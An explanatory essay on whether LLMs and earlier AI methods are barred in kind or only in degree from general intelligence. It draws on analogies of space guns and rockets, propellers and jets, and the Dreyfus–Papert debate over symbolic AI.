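# Whether some AI methods are unable in kind, not just in degree, to reach general intelligence

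## What does it mean for a method to differ in kind?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of a machine to learn and do nearly any intellectual task that a person can. Some researchers think the methods behind present AI systems, above all large language models, can reach it by growing larger, perhaps with modest additions. Others think the methods are of the wrong kind, so no increase in size would be enough. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. If the gap is one of degree, the date of AGI depends mostly on how fast developers add computation, whereas a gap in kind would make it depend on a discovery that nobody can schedule.

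### Networks, training and scale

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which engineers tune on data instead of writing rules by hand. The input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results on. During training, a separate procedure measures the error in the output, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats these steps for a very large number of examples.

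A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network first trained to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "the capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to each possible next piece, and training raises the probability of the piece that actually followed. To produce text, the program picks a likely piece, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Nearly all LLMs use a 2017 design called the transformer. For each position in a text, a transformer computes how much every earlier position matters to it and mixes in information accordingly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed by Musser (2026) in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, argues that predicting text is unusual among narrow tasks because doing it well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar.

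Most developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the result, and the training procedure makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. This requires a way to tell good results from bad, but no examples to copy.

Scaling means enlarging a method with more computation, data or weights while leaving its design alone. As these inputs grow, prediction error falls along a fairly regular curve, and researchers call the formula fitted to this curve a scaling law. The computation used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. They also distinguish the question of whether prediction error will keep following the curve from the question of whether the curve leads to general intelligence at all.

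### One goal, many definitions

The second question can't be answered without a definition of general intelligence, and definitions differ. OpenAI's charter describes systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Surveys of AI researchers often concern machines that outperform people at every task. In one 2023 survey, the median date for such machines was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour, which requires economic deployment as well as ability, was 2116.

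In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues grade AI systems against a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities that psychologists distinguish. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory a conspicuous weakness. Both models are old by now, but scoring them this way treats AGI as a matter of degree. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts the researcher François Chollet's objection to test scores as such, which is that they measure skill, and a developer can raise skill with enough training data. Chollet wants to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. By that standard, a model could improve at every known task and come no closer to general intelligence.

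Even "human-level" is imprecise. People differ enormously, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that nobody has agreed on a list of tasks, a way to combine abilities or a budget of resources for the comparison. Breadth is also separate from level. Musser notes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas concludes that AGI arrived with the first LLMs.

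Two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree on whether it is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes such a dispute in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. Another arose in September 2026, when NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test.

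### Degree, kind and cost

Once the goal is set, the claim can be stated exactly. A method class is the set of systems the claim covers, such as all transformers trained only to predict text. Let *P(s)* be the best performance of any system in the class at scale *s*, and let *g* be the performance needed to reach the goal.

- The gap is one of degree if some affordable *s* gives *P(s)* ≥ *g*.
- The gap is one of kind if *P(s)* < *g* for every *s*, however large.
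- The goal is merely unaffordable if some *s* gives *P(s)* ≥ *g*, but every such *s* costs more than anyone can pay.

When a method would need more resources than its developers have, people often mistake this for a difference in kind, because the developers never reach the goal in either case. Steady progress does not refute a claimed difference in kind, since *P(s)* can rise forever and still stay below *g*. A plateau does not prove the claim either.

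An invented example shows how little the early results reveal. Three methods take the same test, which has a pass mark of 80 out of 100. After the first experiment, their developers can increase computation tenfold at most ten times. Each of the first four increases adds ten points to every method's score, taking all three from 0 to 40. After that, method A keeps gaining ten points each time, method B gains five and then half as much with each further increase, and method C gains two each time.

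| Tenfold increases | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 50 | 45 | 42 |
| 6 | 60 | 47.5 | 44 |
| 8 | 80 | 49.4 | 48 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.8 | 52 |
| 24 | 100 | just under 50 | 80 |

Method A passes within budget, so it fell short only in degree. Method B's later gains can never total more than ten points, so it stays below 50 and differs in kind. Method C does pass, after 24 increases. If its fourth increase cost $100 million, the twenty-fourth would cost $10²⁸ at the same prices, roughly a hundred trillion times the world's annual economic output.

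After four increases, the methods cannot be told apart by their scores. After eight, B scores higher than C, although of the two only C can reach the goal. Cheaper chips or more efficient training might one day make C practical, but they would not help B reach the goal.

Two systems can also perform almost equally well despite having very different designs. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) imagines a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely crawl, and a hobbyist whose home-built car is almost as fast as the slowest of them. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank needs an afternoon of tinkering to reach full speed, while the home-built car might need two centuries of engineering to go that fast. Grace was arguing against the idea that an AI that matches the least able human must be about to match the most able, but the warning applies to any forecast that estimates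 the remaining work from current performance.

### How a method could be barred

If *P(s)* stays below *g* at every scale, some feature of the method class, called the barrier, must keep it there. There are four places to look for the barrier.

- The method cannot represent the solution, because no setting of its weights computes the right answer. A straight line cannot follow the arc of a thrown ball, whatever slope one gives it and however many measurements one takes.
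- The method cannot learn the solution from its data. A good setting exists, but the data do not single it out. A network that gets only black-and-white photographs will not find out which of two grey cars is red, though its weights could easily store the fact.
- Training does not push towards the solution. If the task is to predict the moves of average chess players, the best possible network reproduces their blunders. A reward for winning would push the same network somewhere else.
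- The system lacks a part. A program that stores nothing between sessions cannot recall yesterday's conversation, however well it handles today's.

These call for different remedies (a new design, other data, another training goal, an extra component), and some are much easier to carry out than others. Critics of LLMs tend to name several barriers together. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, argues in the summary by Sarma and colleagues that LLMs can never match people because they lack a world model, sensory grounding and the ability to plan. The complaint about sensory grounding concerns data, while the one about planning could concern a missing component or the training. The world model, an internal representation that a system can use to predict the results of actions, is the hardest to classify because a network might form one in its weights if prediction requires it, without anyone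 adding a separate component. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks do this.

A claim that a method differs in kind therefore needs a fixed class of methods, a fixed goal and a named barrier. If the class is loose, critics can exclude any system that succeeds by saying it was no longer really a language model. If the goal is loose, they can raise the bar after each success. If they name no barrier, they have only a list of things the method has not done yet, and they could have written such a list equally well for methods A, B and C at 40 points. Optimists similarly need to say which additions count as modest before "scaling plus modest additions" predicts anything.

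*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) comes closer to this standard than most. Bakshi takes the goal to be the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information, and takes LLMs built on transformers as the main method class. The paper lists 23 constraints on general intelligence and makes five predictions, each with a result that would refute it. Bakshi mainly argues that the constraints belong to different levels of description, including computation, evolution, law and economics, and that no level reduces to another. Bakshi infers from this that neither scaling nor any single advance in design can produce AGI.

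The inference looks weak. Economics does not reduce to physics either, in the sense that no physical definition captures what money is, yet building an economy requires no non-physical ingredient. Irreducibility limits how one description can be explained in terms of another, but it does not show that progress under one cannot bring about progress under the other. Bakshi also acknowledges that human intelligence is the only example available, which makes it hard to distinguish what any general intelligence would require from what people merely happen to have.

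### Is general intelligence a threshold?

A separate dispute is whether general intelligence itself is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a scheme that classifies systems as narrow or general with a later proposal for five levels of generality. Neither view settles whether LLMs can reach general intelligence. There might be a sharp threshold that LLMs cross through scaling, or a continuum on which they stop halfway.

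Thane Ruthenis argued for a threshold in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk has long been discussed. The post mainly compares the threshold to Turing completeness. A set of rules is Turing-complete if, given enough memory and time, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Rules that fall even slightly short cannot, so the boundary is sharp. Ruthenis holds that human thought is universal in a similar way. In this view, people can model any mathematical object, using pen and paper when memory runs out, and can build new abstractions on old ones without any known limit.

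A commenter, cfoster0, replied that the comparison supports the opposite conclusion, because the threshold for Turing completeness is extremely low. Even Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on itself and its two neighbours, is Turing complete. If the threshold for minds is similarly low, the neural networks of 1995 may have already passed it, and everything since has been accumulation. cfoster0 then asked where the jump was supposed to be. A jump in architecture happened long ago. As for the learning algorithm, other animals also remember, pursue goals and try things out. The contents of human minds changed enormously, but gradually, through language and culture.

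Ruthenis answered that Turing completeness is only a precondition for general intelligence, which Ruthenis defined as a planning algorithm that can use any new concept as soon as the mind has formed it, without practice. For example, a person who has forgotten all about tic-tac-toe, hears the rules and gets an hour to think will comfortably beat an opponent who moves at random, and will have seen that the centre square is valuable before playing even an imaginary game. cfoster0 was not persuaded, arguing that programmers have been combining planning algorithms with universal computers for decades, and that the gains have been small compared with those from other improvements.

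cfoster0 seems to be right about the comparison itself. Turing completeness concerns what a system could compute with unlimited memory and time, so it is relevant to whether a method can represent a solution but has very little bearing on whether the method will learn one. The revised claim about planning avoids this objection but is hard to test. Ruthenis thinks it is hardly possible to tell a weak general intelligence from a very capable system without general intelligence by observing their behaviour.

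Other commenters looked for a middle position. One agreed that universality is binary but expected systems to reach it through continuous growth in what they learn, with no leap in ability when they do. Another offered the series *a* + *ar* + *ar*² + …, which sums to *a*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is between 0 and 1. The sum is 2*a* at *r* = 0.5, 5*a* at 0.8 and 10*a* at 0.9, but it has no finite value at 1. A steady rise in one quantity can bring growing returns for a long time and then a break, so smooth progress to date is no evidence against a threshold ahead.

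Ruthenis's view of LLMs shows why the definitions matter. In one post, Ruthenis describes them as vast stocks of learned patterns that adapt to new inputs only in ways learned in training, and says that scaling will not take them to general intelligence. Ruthenis also grants that in the limit such a stock might cover every type of problem, but calls this a ruinously inefficient way to get there. Taken literally, that is a claim about efficiency rather than kind. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis made a broader claim, expecting none of the currently known avenues of progress to suffice for AGI. A comment that September under Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025) was firmer still about LLMs, but left about a 20% chance that they scale to a transformative technology or something more drastic.

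The 2023 post also cited the lack of scientific breakthroughs from LLMs as evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model produced the proof and that GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified it. When AGI Society described the proof that month, it had not yet been independently scrutinized. If the proof holds, it counts against Ruthenis only if such a model still belongs to the class of systems the post was about.

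## Why could a rocket reach the Moon when a cannon could not?

A common example of a difference in kind, which critics of LLMs have borrowed, is a cannon aimed at the Moon. No cannon, however large, could carry a crew there, while rockets have done so since 1968. Physics mostly supports this claim, but a cannon faces several separate obstacles, and only some of them would remain no matter how large it was.

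### Verne's cannon

In Jules Verne's novel *From the Earth to the Moon* (1865), the members of a Baltimore gun club cast a 900-foot iron cannon, sunk upright in the Florida soil. They load it with 400,000 pounds of guncotton, an explosive made by soaking cotton in nitric acid. They plan to fire a hollow aluminium shell of about 20,000 pounds, which later takes on three passengers, at 12,000 yards a second, or 11 km/s. The fastest gun they know of fires at 800 yards a second.

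A shell that accelerates evenly along a barrel of length *L* and leaves it at speed *v* has an acceleration of *v*²/2*L*. With *v* = 10,970 m/s and *L* = 274 m, that is about 220,000 m/s², or 22,000 times the acceleration of gravity (*g*). The trip up the barrel takes a twentieth of a second. The guncotton fills the bottom 55 m, so the shell has only 219 m in which to accelerate, which raises the figure to 28,000 *g*. Both figures are averages, and the peak acceleration in a real gun would be higher because the pressure peaks early.

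At 22,000 g, a 70 kg passenger would press on the floor with the weight of about 1,500 tonnes. Padding would not help, because the passenger has to reach the same speed as the shell in nearly the same distance. A longer barrel would reduce the acceleration, but trained people lying on their backs can stand only roughly 10 g for a minute or two, and a 10 g barrel would have to be about 610 km long. Such a barrel is consistent with the formula, so if acceleration were the only problem, a crewed gun would be too expensive to build but not impossible.

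Air resistance would take about half the speed of even a well-streamlined shell (with a drag coefficient of 0.2) on the way up, though Verne's gunners dismiss it because the shell will be through the atmosphere in five seconds. The air above each square metre of ground weighs about ten tonnes, so a shell nine feet across has to get through some 60 tonnes of air, seven times its own weight. A larger shell of the same shape would lose less speed because its weight grows faster than its cross-section, so air resistance, too, is an obstacle of degree.

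Verne's speed of 12,000 yards a second is also slightly too low. Escape speed, at which an object coasts away from the Earth for good, is 11.2 km/s, and Verne's speed is 2% lower. Without air resistance, a shell fired straight up at that speed would climb about 160,000 km, less than halfway to the Moon, and fall back. It would need about 1% more speed to reach the Moon.

### Why powder guns run out of speed

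Could a powder gun supply that speed at all? The hot gas behind a shell can push only if it keeps up with the shell. It starts at rest in the breech, so part of its energy goes into moving itself, and the faster the shell is already going, the less push remains. For an idealised gun, in which all the powder burns before the shell moves and the bore is as wide as the chamber, the pressure on the base of the shell is

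*p* = *p*₀ (1 − *v*/*v*ₘₐₓ)^(2γ/(γ − 1)), where *v*ₘₐₓ = 2*c*/(γ − 1).

Here *p*₀ is the starting pressure, *c* is the speed of sound in the hot gas and γ describes how the gas cools as it expands. Typical values for powder gas are *c* = 1,100 m/s and γ = 1.25, which give a *v*ₘₐₓ of 8.8 km/s. The shell cannot exceed this speed, however long the barrel is. The pressure on the shell falls to 30% of *p*₀ at 1 km/s, 8% at 2 km/s and about 0.2% at 4 km/s.

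A wider chamber raises the ceiling on the projectile's speed by about 6%, and with γ = 1.2 the ceiling is close to escape speed. This makes little practical difference, because the gas has almost stopped pushing the projectile well before it reaches half that speed. A powder gun therefore behaves much like the invented method B, whose gains kept shrinking and never added up to enough to pass.

Project HARP, a joint American and Canadian programme of the 1960s, fired instruments into the upper atmosphere from old naval guns. Its engineers smoothed the rifling of a 16-inch barrel and welded a 51-foot extension to the end. *HARP 5-Inch and 16-Inch Guns at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona* (Murphy and Bull, 1967) reports that in November 1966 the 119-foot gun at Yuma fired a 185-pound projectile to 590,000 feet, or 180 km. Guinness World Records' *Highest altitude reached by a gun-fired projectile*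 still lists that shot. The gun's best muzzle speed was 7,100 feet a second (2.2 km/s), nearly three times what the Navy's powder was designed to give a standard shell. That is only about a fifth of escape speed and, because energy increases with the square of speed, less than 4% of the energy needed to escape.

The same report gives a check on the theory. An extension made the barrel of HARP's gun in Barbados about 75% longer, which should have raised the muzzle speed by 32% if the push had stayed constant. The speed actually rose by 12.5%, from 5,600 to 6,300 feet a second. Pumping most of the air out of the barrel added roughly another 150 feet a second, and lighting the charge at several points at once added about 500. Even with these improvements, the gun fell far short of the speed needed to reach the Moon.

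But this limit applies only to guns that use powder. Sound travels much faster in a light gas than in a heavy one at the same temperature, so a light gas can keep pushing a faster shell. In the late 1980s the US government began a successor project, SHARP, whose gun used compressed hydrogen instead of explosives, according to Amusing Planet's *Project HARP* (2022). Laboratory guns that use hydrogen have fired small pellets at more than 7 km/s. The claim that no powder gun can reach escape speed is close to a law of nature, but the speed of powder gas does not support the broader claim that no gun can.

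### Why a gun cannot put anything into orbit by itself

A gun on the ground cannot put a shell into orbit, however fast it fires. Low orbit takes about 7.8 km/s, well under escape speed, but a gun that reached that speed, or even 10 km/s, would still fail. Below escape speed, an object coasting in the Earth's gravity follows an ellipse with the Earth's centre at one focus. An ellipse is a closed curve, so the path leads back to where the coasting began, which for a shell is the muzzle, on the ground. The shell therefore hits the Earth before it completes a lap. More speed only stretches the ellipse, until at escape speed the shell leaves the Earth.

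This obstacle is strictly one of kind, because no muzzle speed removes it. Overcoming it takes a second push. If a small rocket fires near the top of the climb, it lifts the low point of the ellipse clear of the ground and the atmosphere, and the object stays up.

HARP's engineers planned to reach orbit by firing a rocket from a gun. Murphy and Bull's *Review of the High Altitude Research Program (HARP)* (1966) describes computer studies of a three-stage, 2,000-pound rocket that could reach orbit after leaving the 16-inch gun at 4,500 feet a second (1.4 km/s). The rocket stages were to supply most of the speed, and the gun would serve as a cheap, reusable first stage. The parts of the steering system had survived 10,000 g in test firings, and the engineers had hardened one scientific probe to 30,000 g, more than the average acceleration in Verne's cannon. The orbital rocket, Martlet 4, was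 still far from finished when Murphy and Bull described it in *Aerospace Application of Gun Launched Projectiles and Rockets* (1967). The project then ran out of money, and nobody built the rocket.

With a faster gun, the rocket could be small. Without air resistance, a projectile fired from a hydrogen gun at 7 km/s, about 12° above the horizon, would coast up to 400 km, where it would be 1.2 km/s too slow for a circular orbit. An ordinary rocket motor could add that speed by burning a third of the projectile's mass.

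So the answer to "can a gun do it?" changes with the job.

| Goal | Can a gun do it? | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a rugged probe to 180 km | Yes, HARP did | Muzzle speed of about 2 km/s |
| Send a rugged object away from the Earth | Not with powder; perhaps with a light gas | Gas speed, then air resistance and heating |
| Put a satellite in orbit | Not alone; with a rocket stage, yes | The path leads back to the muzzle |
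| Carry a crew to the Moon | No gun of a length anyone could build | Acceleration |

The U.S. Army's *Space cannon blasts into 1960's space race* rules out launching a crew by cannon: "Manned missions are out of the question." The cannon in the analogy carries a crew, and the analogy would be much weaker if it carried other cargo.

### What the rocket does differently

A rocket carries its propellant and throws it out backwards, so it needs no air to push against. Many people doubted this when Robert Goddard, the American rocket pioneer, began his work. Goddard replied in Scientific American that in experiments the push was even greater at one fifteen-hundredth of normal air pressure.

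Suppose the gas leaves at speed *v*ₑ relative to the rocket. When a rocket of mass *m* throws out a small mass d*m*, conservation of momentum gives it a gain in speed d*v* = *v*ₑ d*m*/*m*. Adding up these gains while the mass falls from *m*₀ with full tanks to *m*₁ with empty ones gives the rocket equation:

Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁).

The important difference is that the gas in a gun starts at rest and must accelerate to keep up with the shell, while the gas in a rocket is already moving at the vehicle's speed. The last kilogram of propellant therefore gives as much thrust as the first and, with less mass left to move, a larger gain in speed. A rocket can exceed its own exhaust speed, reaching twice that speed when *m*₀/*m*₁ is about 7.4 and three times when it is about 20. The equation sets no upper limit on speed, though the required mass ratio rises steeply.

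Kerosene burnt with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 3 km/s. To gain 11.2 km/s, *m*₀/*m*₁ must be e^(11.2/3), or about 42, which means 41 tonnes of propellant for every tonne of everything else, including the tanks and engines. (This leaves out the extra 1 or 2 km/s needed to overcome air and gravity during the climb.) If the tanks and engines make up a tenth of the rocket's mass, then even with no payload *m*₀/*m*₁ is only 10, and the top speed is 3 × ln 10 = 6.9 km/s. A larger rocket with the same proportions has the same top speed, so a single-stage rocket built this way cannot leave the Earth at any size, any more than a powder gun can.

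Staging gets round the problem. The rocket drops its empty tanks and heavy engines so that it stops burning propellant to accelerate them. If tanks and engines still make up a tenth of each stage and the stages contribute equally to the speed, two stages need about 270 tonnes at lift-off for each tonne of payload, three need about 110, and four about 90. This change of layout made an impossible flight possible, though expensive, without the discovery of a better fuel or a new principle.

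The crew also survives. If the engines run for ten minutes in all, a gain of 11.2 km/s averages less than 2 g.

### Bickerton's calculation

In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton claimed to prove that reaching the Moon was impossible. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made the proof famous in a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints. Bickerton reasoned that a projectile needs a speed of 7 miles a second to escape the Earth, and that at this speed each gram carries 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive available, releases less than 1,500 calories a gram, so even with nothing to carry, it has less than a tenth of the energy it needs to escape.

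The arithmetic is right. The mistake is assuming that each gram of explosive must lift itself off the Earth. Clarke pointed out that the fuel can burn close to the ground and stay behind, as long as it passes its energy to the payload. If a gram of fuel has a tenth of the required energy, the rocket needs at least ten grams of fuel per gram of payload. Clarke added that mixtures such as kerosene and liquid oxygen hold much more energy for their weight than nitroglycerine does, as earlier writers on rockets had explained.

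Clarke's ratio of ten to one is a minimum, because the exhaust also carries off energy. The rocket equation gives a better figure. If all of Bickerton's own 1,500 calories went into the motion of the exhaust, the exhaust would leave at 3.5 km/s, and the rocket would need a mass ratio of 24 to reach 7 miles a second. That ratio is awkward for an engineer but far from impossible.

Bickerton's passage speaks of "shooting at the moon", and the editor of the reprint reads it as a criticism of a space gun. If so, Bickerton was right that a powder gun could not reach the Moon, but his argument does not show it. Verne's cannon burns 20 pounds of guncotton for each pound of shell. At about 1,000 calories per gram of guncotton, that gives 20,000 calories per gram of shell, more than the 15,180 required. The cannon fails because its gas does not move fast enough to deliver that energy to the shell,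 and Bickerton's calculation does not mention gas speed.

Two of Clarke's other cases involved a slightly different mistake. In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a round trip to the Moon would take a million tons at lift-off for each pound of payload. Clarke put the true figure at very roughly one ton. Campbell had chosen a wasteful route and an acceleration so gentle that the rocket would burn most of its fuel holding itself up against gravity. In May 1945 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, correctly calculated that a very long-range rocket must be more than 90% fuel, and left the House of Lords to conclude that it was impracticable. The Soviet Union accepted much the same figure and built a 200-ton rocket, which showed that the fuel requirement made such a rocket large but not impracticable.

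Clarke concluded that anything theoretically possible will happen if people want it enough. But his evidence is one-sided, because his chapter is about failed predictions of impossibility and leaves out the correct ones. He mentions perpetual motion only in passing, although sceptics have never yet been wrong about it.

### Propellers and mail coaches

Aircraft engineers between the wars correctly predicted that propeller aircraft would fail under conditions that nobody had yet reached. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1981), Constant, a historian of technology, calls their situation a presumptive anomaly. In a presumptive anomaly, the existing technology still works and is improving, but science implies that it will fail under such conditions, or that something radically different would do much better. Propeller aircraft were getting faster every year when a few engineers began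 to work on their replacement.

Their reason was the speed of sound. An aircraft sends pressure pulses ahead of it through the air, and these crowd together as it speeds up. At the speed of sound, the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission explains, they merge into a shock wave. Propeller tips reach that speed before the rest of the aircraft because they rotate as well as move forward. The tips of a propeller 3 metres across, turning 1,500 times a minute, circle at 236 m/s. When the aircraft flies at 100 m/s, they move through the air at 256 m/s. At 200 m/s, they move at 309 m/s, which is faster than sound travels in the cold air at high altitude. Tests had shown that drag on a blade rises as it nears the speed of sound. More engine power, which had made earlier aircraft faster, would now go largely into making shock waves.

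Gearing delayed the problem. Time reported that the B-29, a Second World War bomber, turned its 16-foot propellers at about a third of engine speed to keep the tips from moving too fast. But the tips also move forward with the aircraft, and gearing can't reduce that speed. In the late 1930s, Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany independently built practical turbojets. A turbojet draws air into a duct, which can slow the air before it reaches the spinning blades. The engine then compresses the air, burns fuel in it and expels it from the back as a fast jet.

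The prediction was only about speed. Propellers were still useful because they use less fuel than jets, and engineers went back to them in the 1970s. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Short Happy Life of the Prop Fan* describes a radical redesign meant to cruise at up to 0.8 times the speed of sound and save 30 to 35% of the fuel. By 1987 the *Washington Post* was promising, in a headline quoted in Bowles and Dawson's *The Advanced Turboprop Project*, that the engine of the future would have propellers. A new blade shape had raised the propeller's speed limit but had not removed it.

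The economist Joseph Schumpeter observed that you can add as many mail coaches as you like and never get a railway. This is true of the design almost by definition, since a coach is not a train, but whether it is true of performance depends on the job. A hundred coaches carry a hundred times as much post as one, so a postmaster short of capacity could sensibly buy more. But no number of coaches would provide next-day delivery from London to Edinburgh, because each coach can go only as fast as its own horses.

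The propeller engineers were right because the speed they wanted created the obstacle they named. Any propeller on a fast enough aircraft meets fast air, however powerful the engine. The engineers could also measure the effect on a blade before anyone built an aircraft that fast. Bickerton's figure of one-tenth was just as precise, but it measured an explosive's ability to lift itself into space, which a flight to the Moon does not require.

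## How have such analogies been used to argue about AI, and how sound are they?

People were comparing AI research to a journey to the Moon before anyone had gone there, and much of the argument still relies on such comparisons. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, conclude that experts who disagree about whether AI will transform society differ less over technical facts than over metaphors, rules of thumb and views of history.

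### The man in the tree

In August 1964 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave a talk about AI at the RAND Corporation. Most of the field then worked on what people now call symbolic AI, programs that manipulate symbols according to hand-written rules. Its founders were confident, and in 1957 one of them, Herbert Simon, had forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem.

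Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the paper that grew out of the talk, described a recurring pattern of early success on easy cases, then bold forecasts, then very little further progress. Translation was the clearest example. Researchers soon had a working mechanical dictionary, but after five government agencies had spent about $16 million over the next ten years, programs still could not use context to choose the right word. Dreyfus quotes the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who thought the early speed had misled people because the many problems they had solved were the easiest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

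Bar-Hillel called this kind of mistake the first-step fallacy. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) recounts that Dreyfus applied the term to the belief that all work on computer intelligence lies along one continuum with AI at the far end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. This way of thinking persisted after symbolic AI. IBM described Watson, its question-answering system, as a first step into a new era of computing, and some observers saw GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, as a step towards general intelligence.

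The tree-climbing analogy comes from Dreyfus's 1965 paper. The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as displacement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the Moon. The climber is higher than before, but that is no evidence that the tree extends any further. In a later version, which Dreyfus credited to his brother Stuart, an engineer, the climber is a monkey.

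Dreyfus did not think the tree analogy alone could show whether AI researchers were on a continuum, where each gain takes more effort than the last, as when an object approaches the speed of light, or facing a discontinuity, like the man in the tree. To decide, he looked for something that people do and programs could not, and found an example in chess. Programmers themselves estimated that a human player considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move. The player notices that a rook is undefended, or that one side of the board looks weak, and only then starts counting out moves and replies. Dreyfus held that this noticing is a different process from counting, even very fast, unconscious counting. In his account, the player's awareness of the whole board, at the edge of attention, makes one part of it look interesting.

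He named two other such abilities, telling the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones and tolerating ambiguity. He argued that good chess, translation and most of everyday life depend on these abilities, so significant progress in those areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example. His argument therefore applied to every program on every digital computer, a much wider class than symbolic AI, and he thought the limit was near.

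### Papert's objections

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, wrote a long reply to Dreyfus. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) is bad-tempered, but it contains an objection that anyone who uses the tree analogy has to answer. Even if the failures showed that the tasks were too much for the computers of the day, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might still manage them. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the puny machines of the first decade, and he never asked how much capacity the tasks would need.

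Dreyfus classed checkers, unlike chess, as programmable, partly on the grounds that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. Papert took seven legal moves a turn as a plausible average for checkers and thirty for chess. Searching twenty moves ahead in checkers then means examining 7²⁰ sequences, or about 80 quadrillion. At a million a second, that would take some 2,500 years, so no checkers program was doing it. A computer that can examine 730 million sequences can search six moves ahead in chess and ten in checkers. The two games therefore differ in degree, and a faster computer can search further ahead in both.

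Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and had described one that lost to a ten-year-old. While his next paper on the subject was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost badly and protested that his remark had been a statement of fact, not a prediction.

Papert distinguished four barriers to building an intelligent robot: things no finite machine can do, gaps in present theory, lack of money, and lack of talented people. He thought the barrier Dreyfus considered absolute was mainly a shortage of money and people. He also thought intelligence rests on a great deal of knowledge, so an intelligent program would have to be large, and the failure of a few small, buggy programs showed almost nothing.

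### How the verdict fared

Dreyfus was wrong about chess, although Simon's forecast was also off by thirty years. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining about 200 million positions a second, without anything like a player's feel for the board. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, works more as Dreyfus said people do. A neural network picks out promising moves, and a search then examines where they lead. But it runs on digital computers, as do the networks that now translate languages and recognise faces, tasks that Dreyfus had also said were largely beyond such machines.

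He did much better on symbolic AI. By the time Dreyfus (1992) published *What Computers Still Can't Do*, most of the field had given up hope that facts and rules would produce general intelligence. The trouble had started with programs that could not follow children's stories because they lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Douglas Lenat was still trying to fix this with Cyc, a large ten-year project to write down what an encyclopedia assumes its readers already know, for instance that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is in Washington too. Lenat wanted the system to eventually learn on its own from books and articles, and gave the project a 60% chance of success.

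Dreyfus had a better argument against Cyc than the tree analogy, in which he identified a barrier and explained why enlarging the system would make it worse. One of Lenat's own examples was "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." To work out whether Mary wanted the dog or the window, a program like Cyc must find the few relevant facts among millions. The more facts it holds, the longer the search, and the rules meant to shorten the search add more items to deal with. But people find relevant facts more easily the more they know about a subject. Dreyfus expected the dream of symbolic AI to be over by the end of the century.

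Cyc continued for decades beyond its ten years without reaching general intelligence, and neural networks now handle sentences like the one about Mary. An LLM stores what it has learnt throughout its weights, not in a list of facts to search, and a network of a given size does the same amount of computation for each piece of text however much it has learnt.

Even so, symbolic AI is not a clear case of a difference in kind. Dreyfus conceded that nobody had proved it impossible. Most researchers switched to methods that worked better, so nobody knows what a version of Cyc a million times larger would have done.

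Neural networks were once in much the same position. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, recall that around 1960 symbolic AI and neural networks both solved easy problems quickly, and critics raised essentially the same objection to each, that there was no reason to think it would extend to the complexity of the real world. In 1969 Papert himself, writing with Marvin Minsky, judged that adding layers to the simple networks of the time would probably be sterile, though they invited others to check. By 1970 hardly anyone was working on neural networks. Someone who applied the first-step objection evenly that year would have dismissed both approaches, yet today's leading AI systems are networks with many layers.

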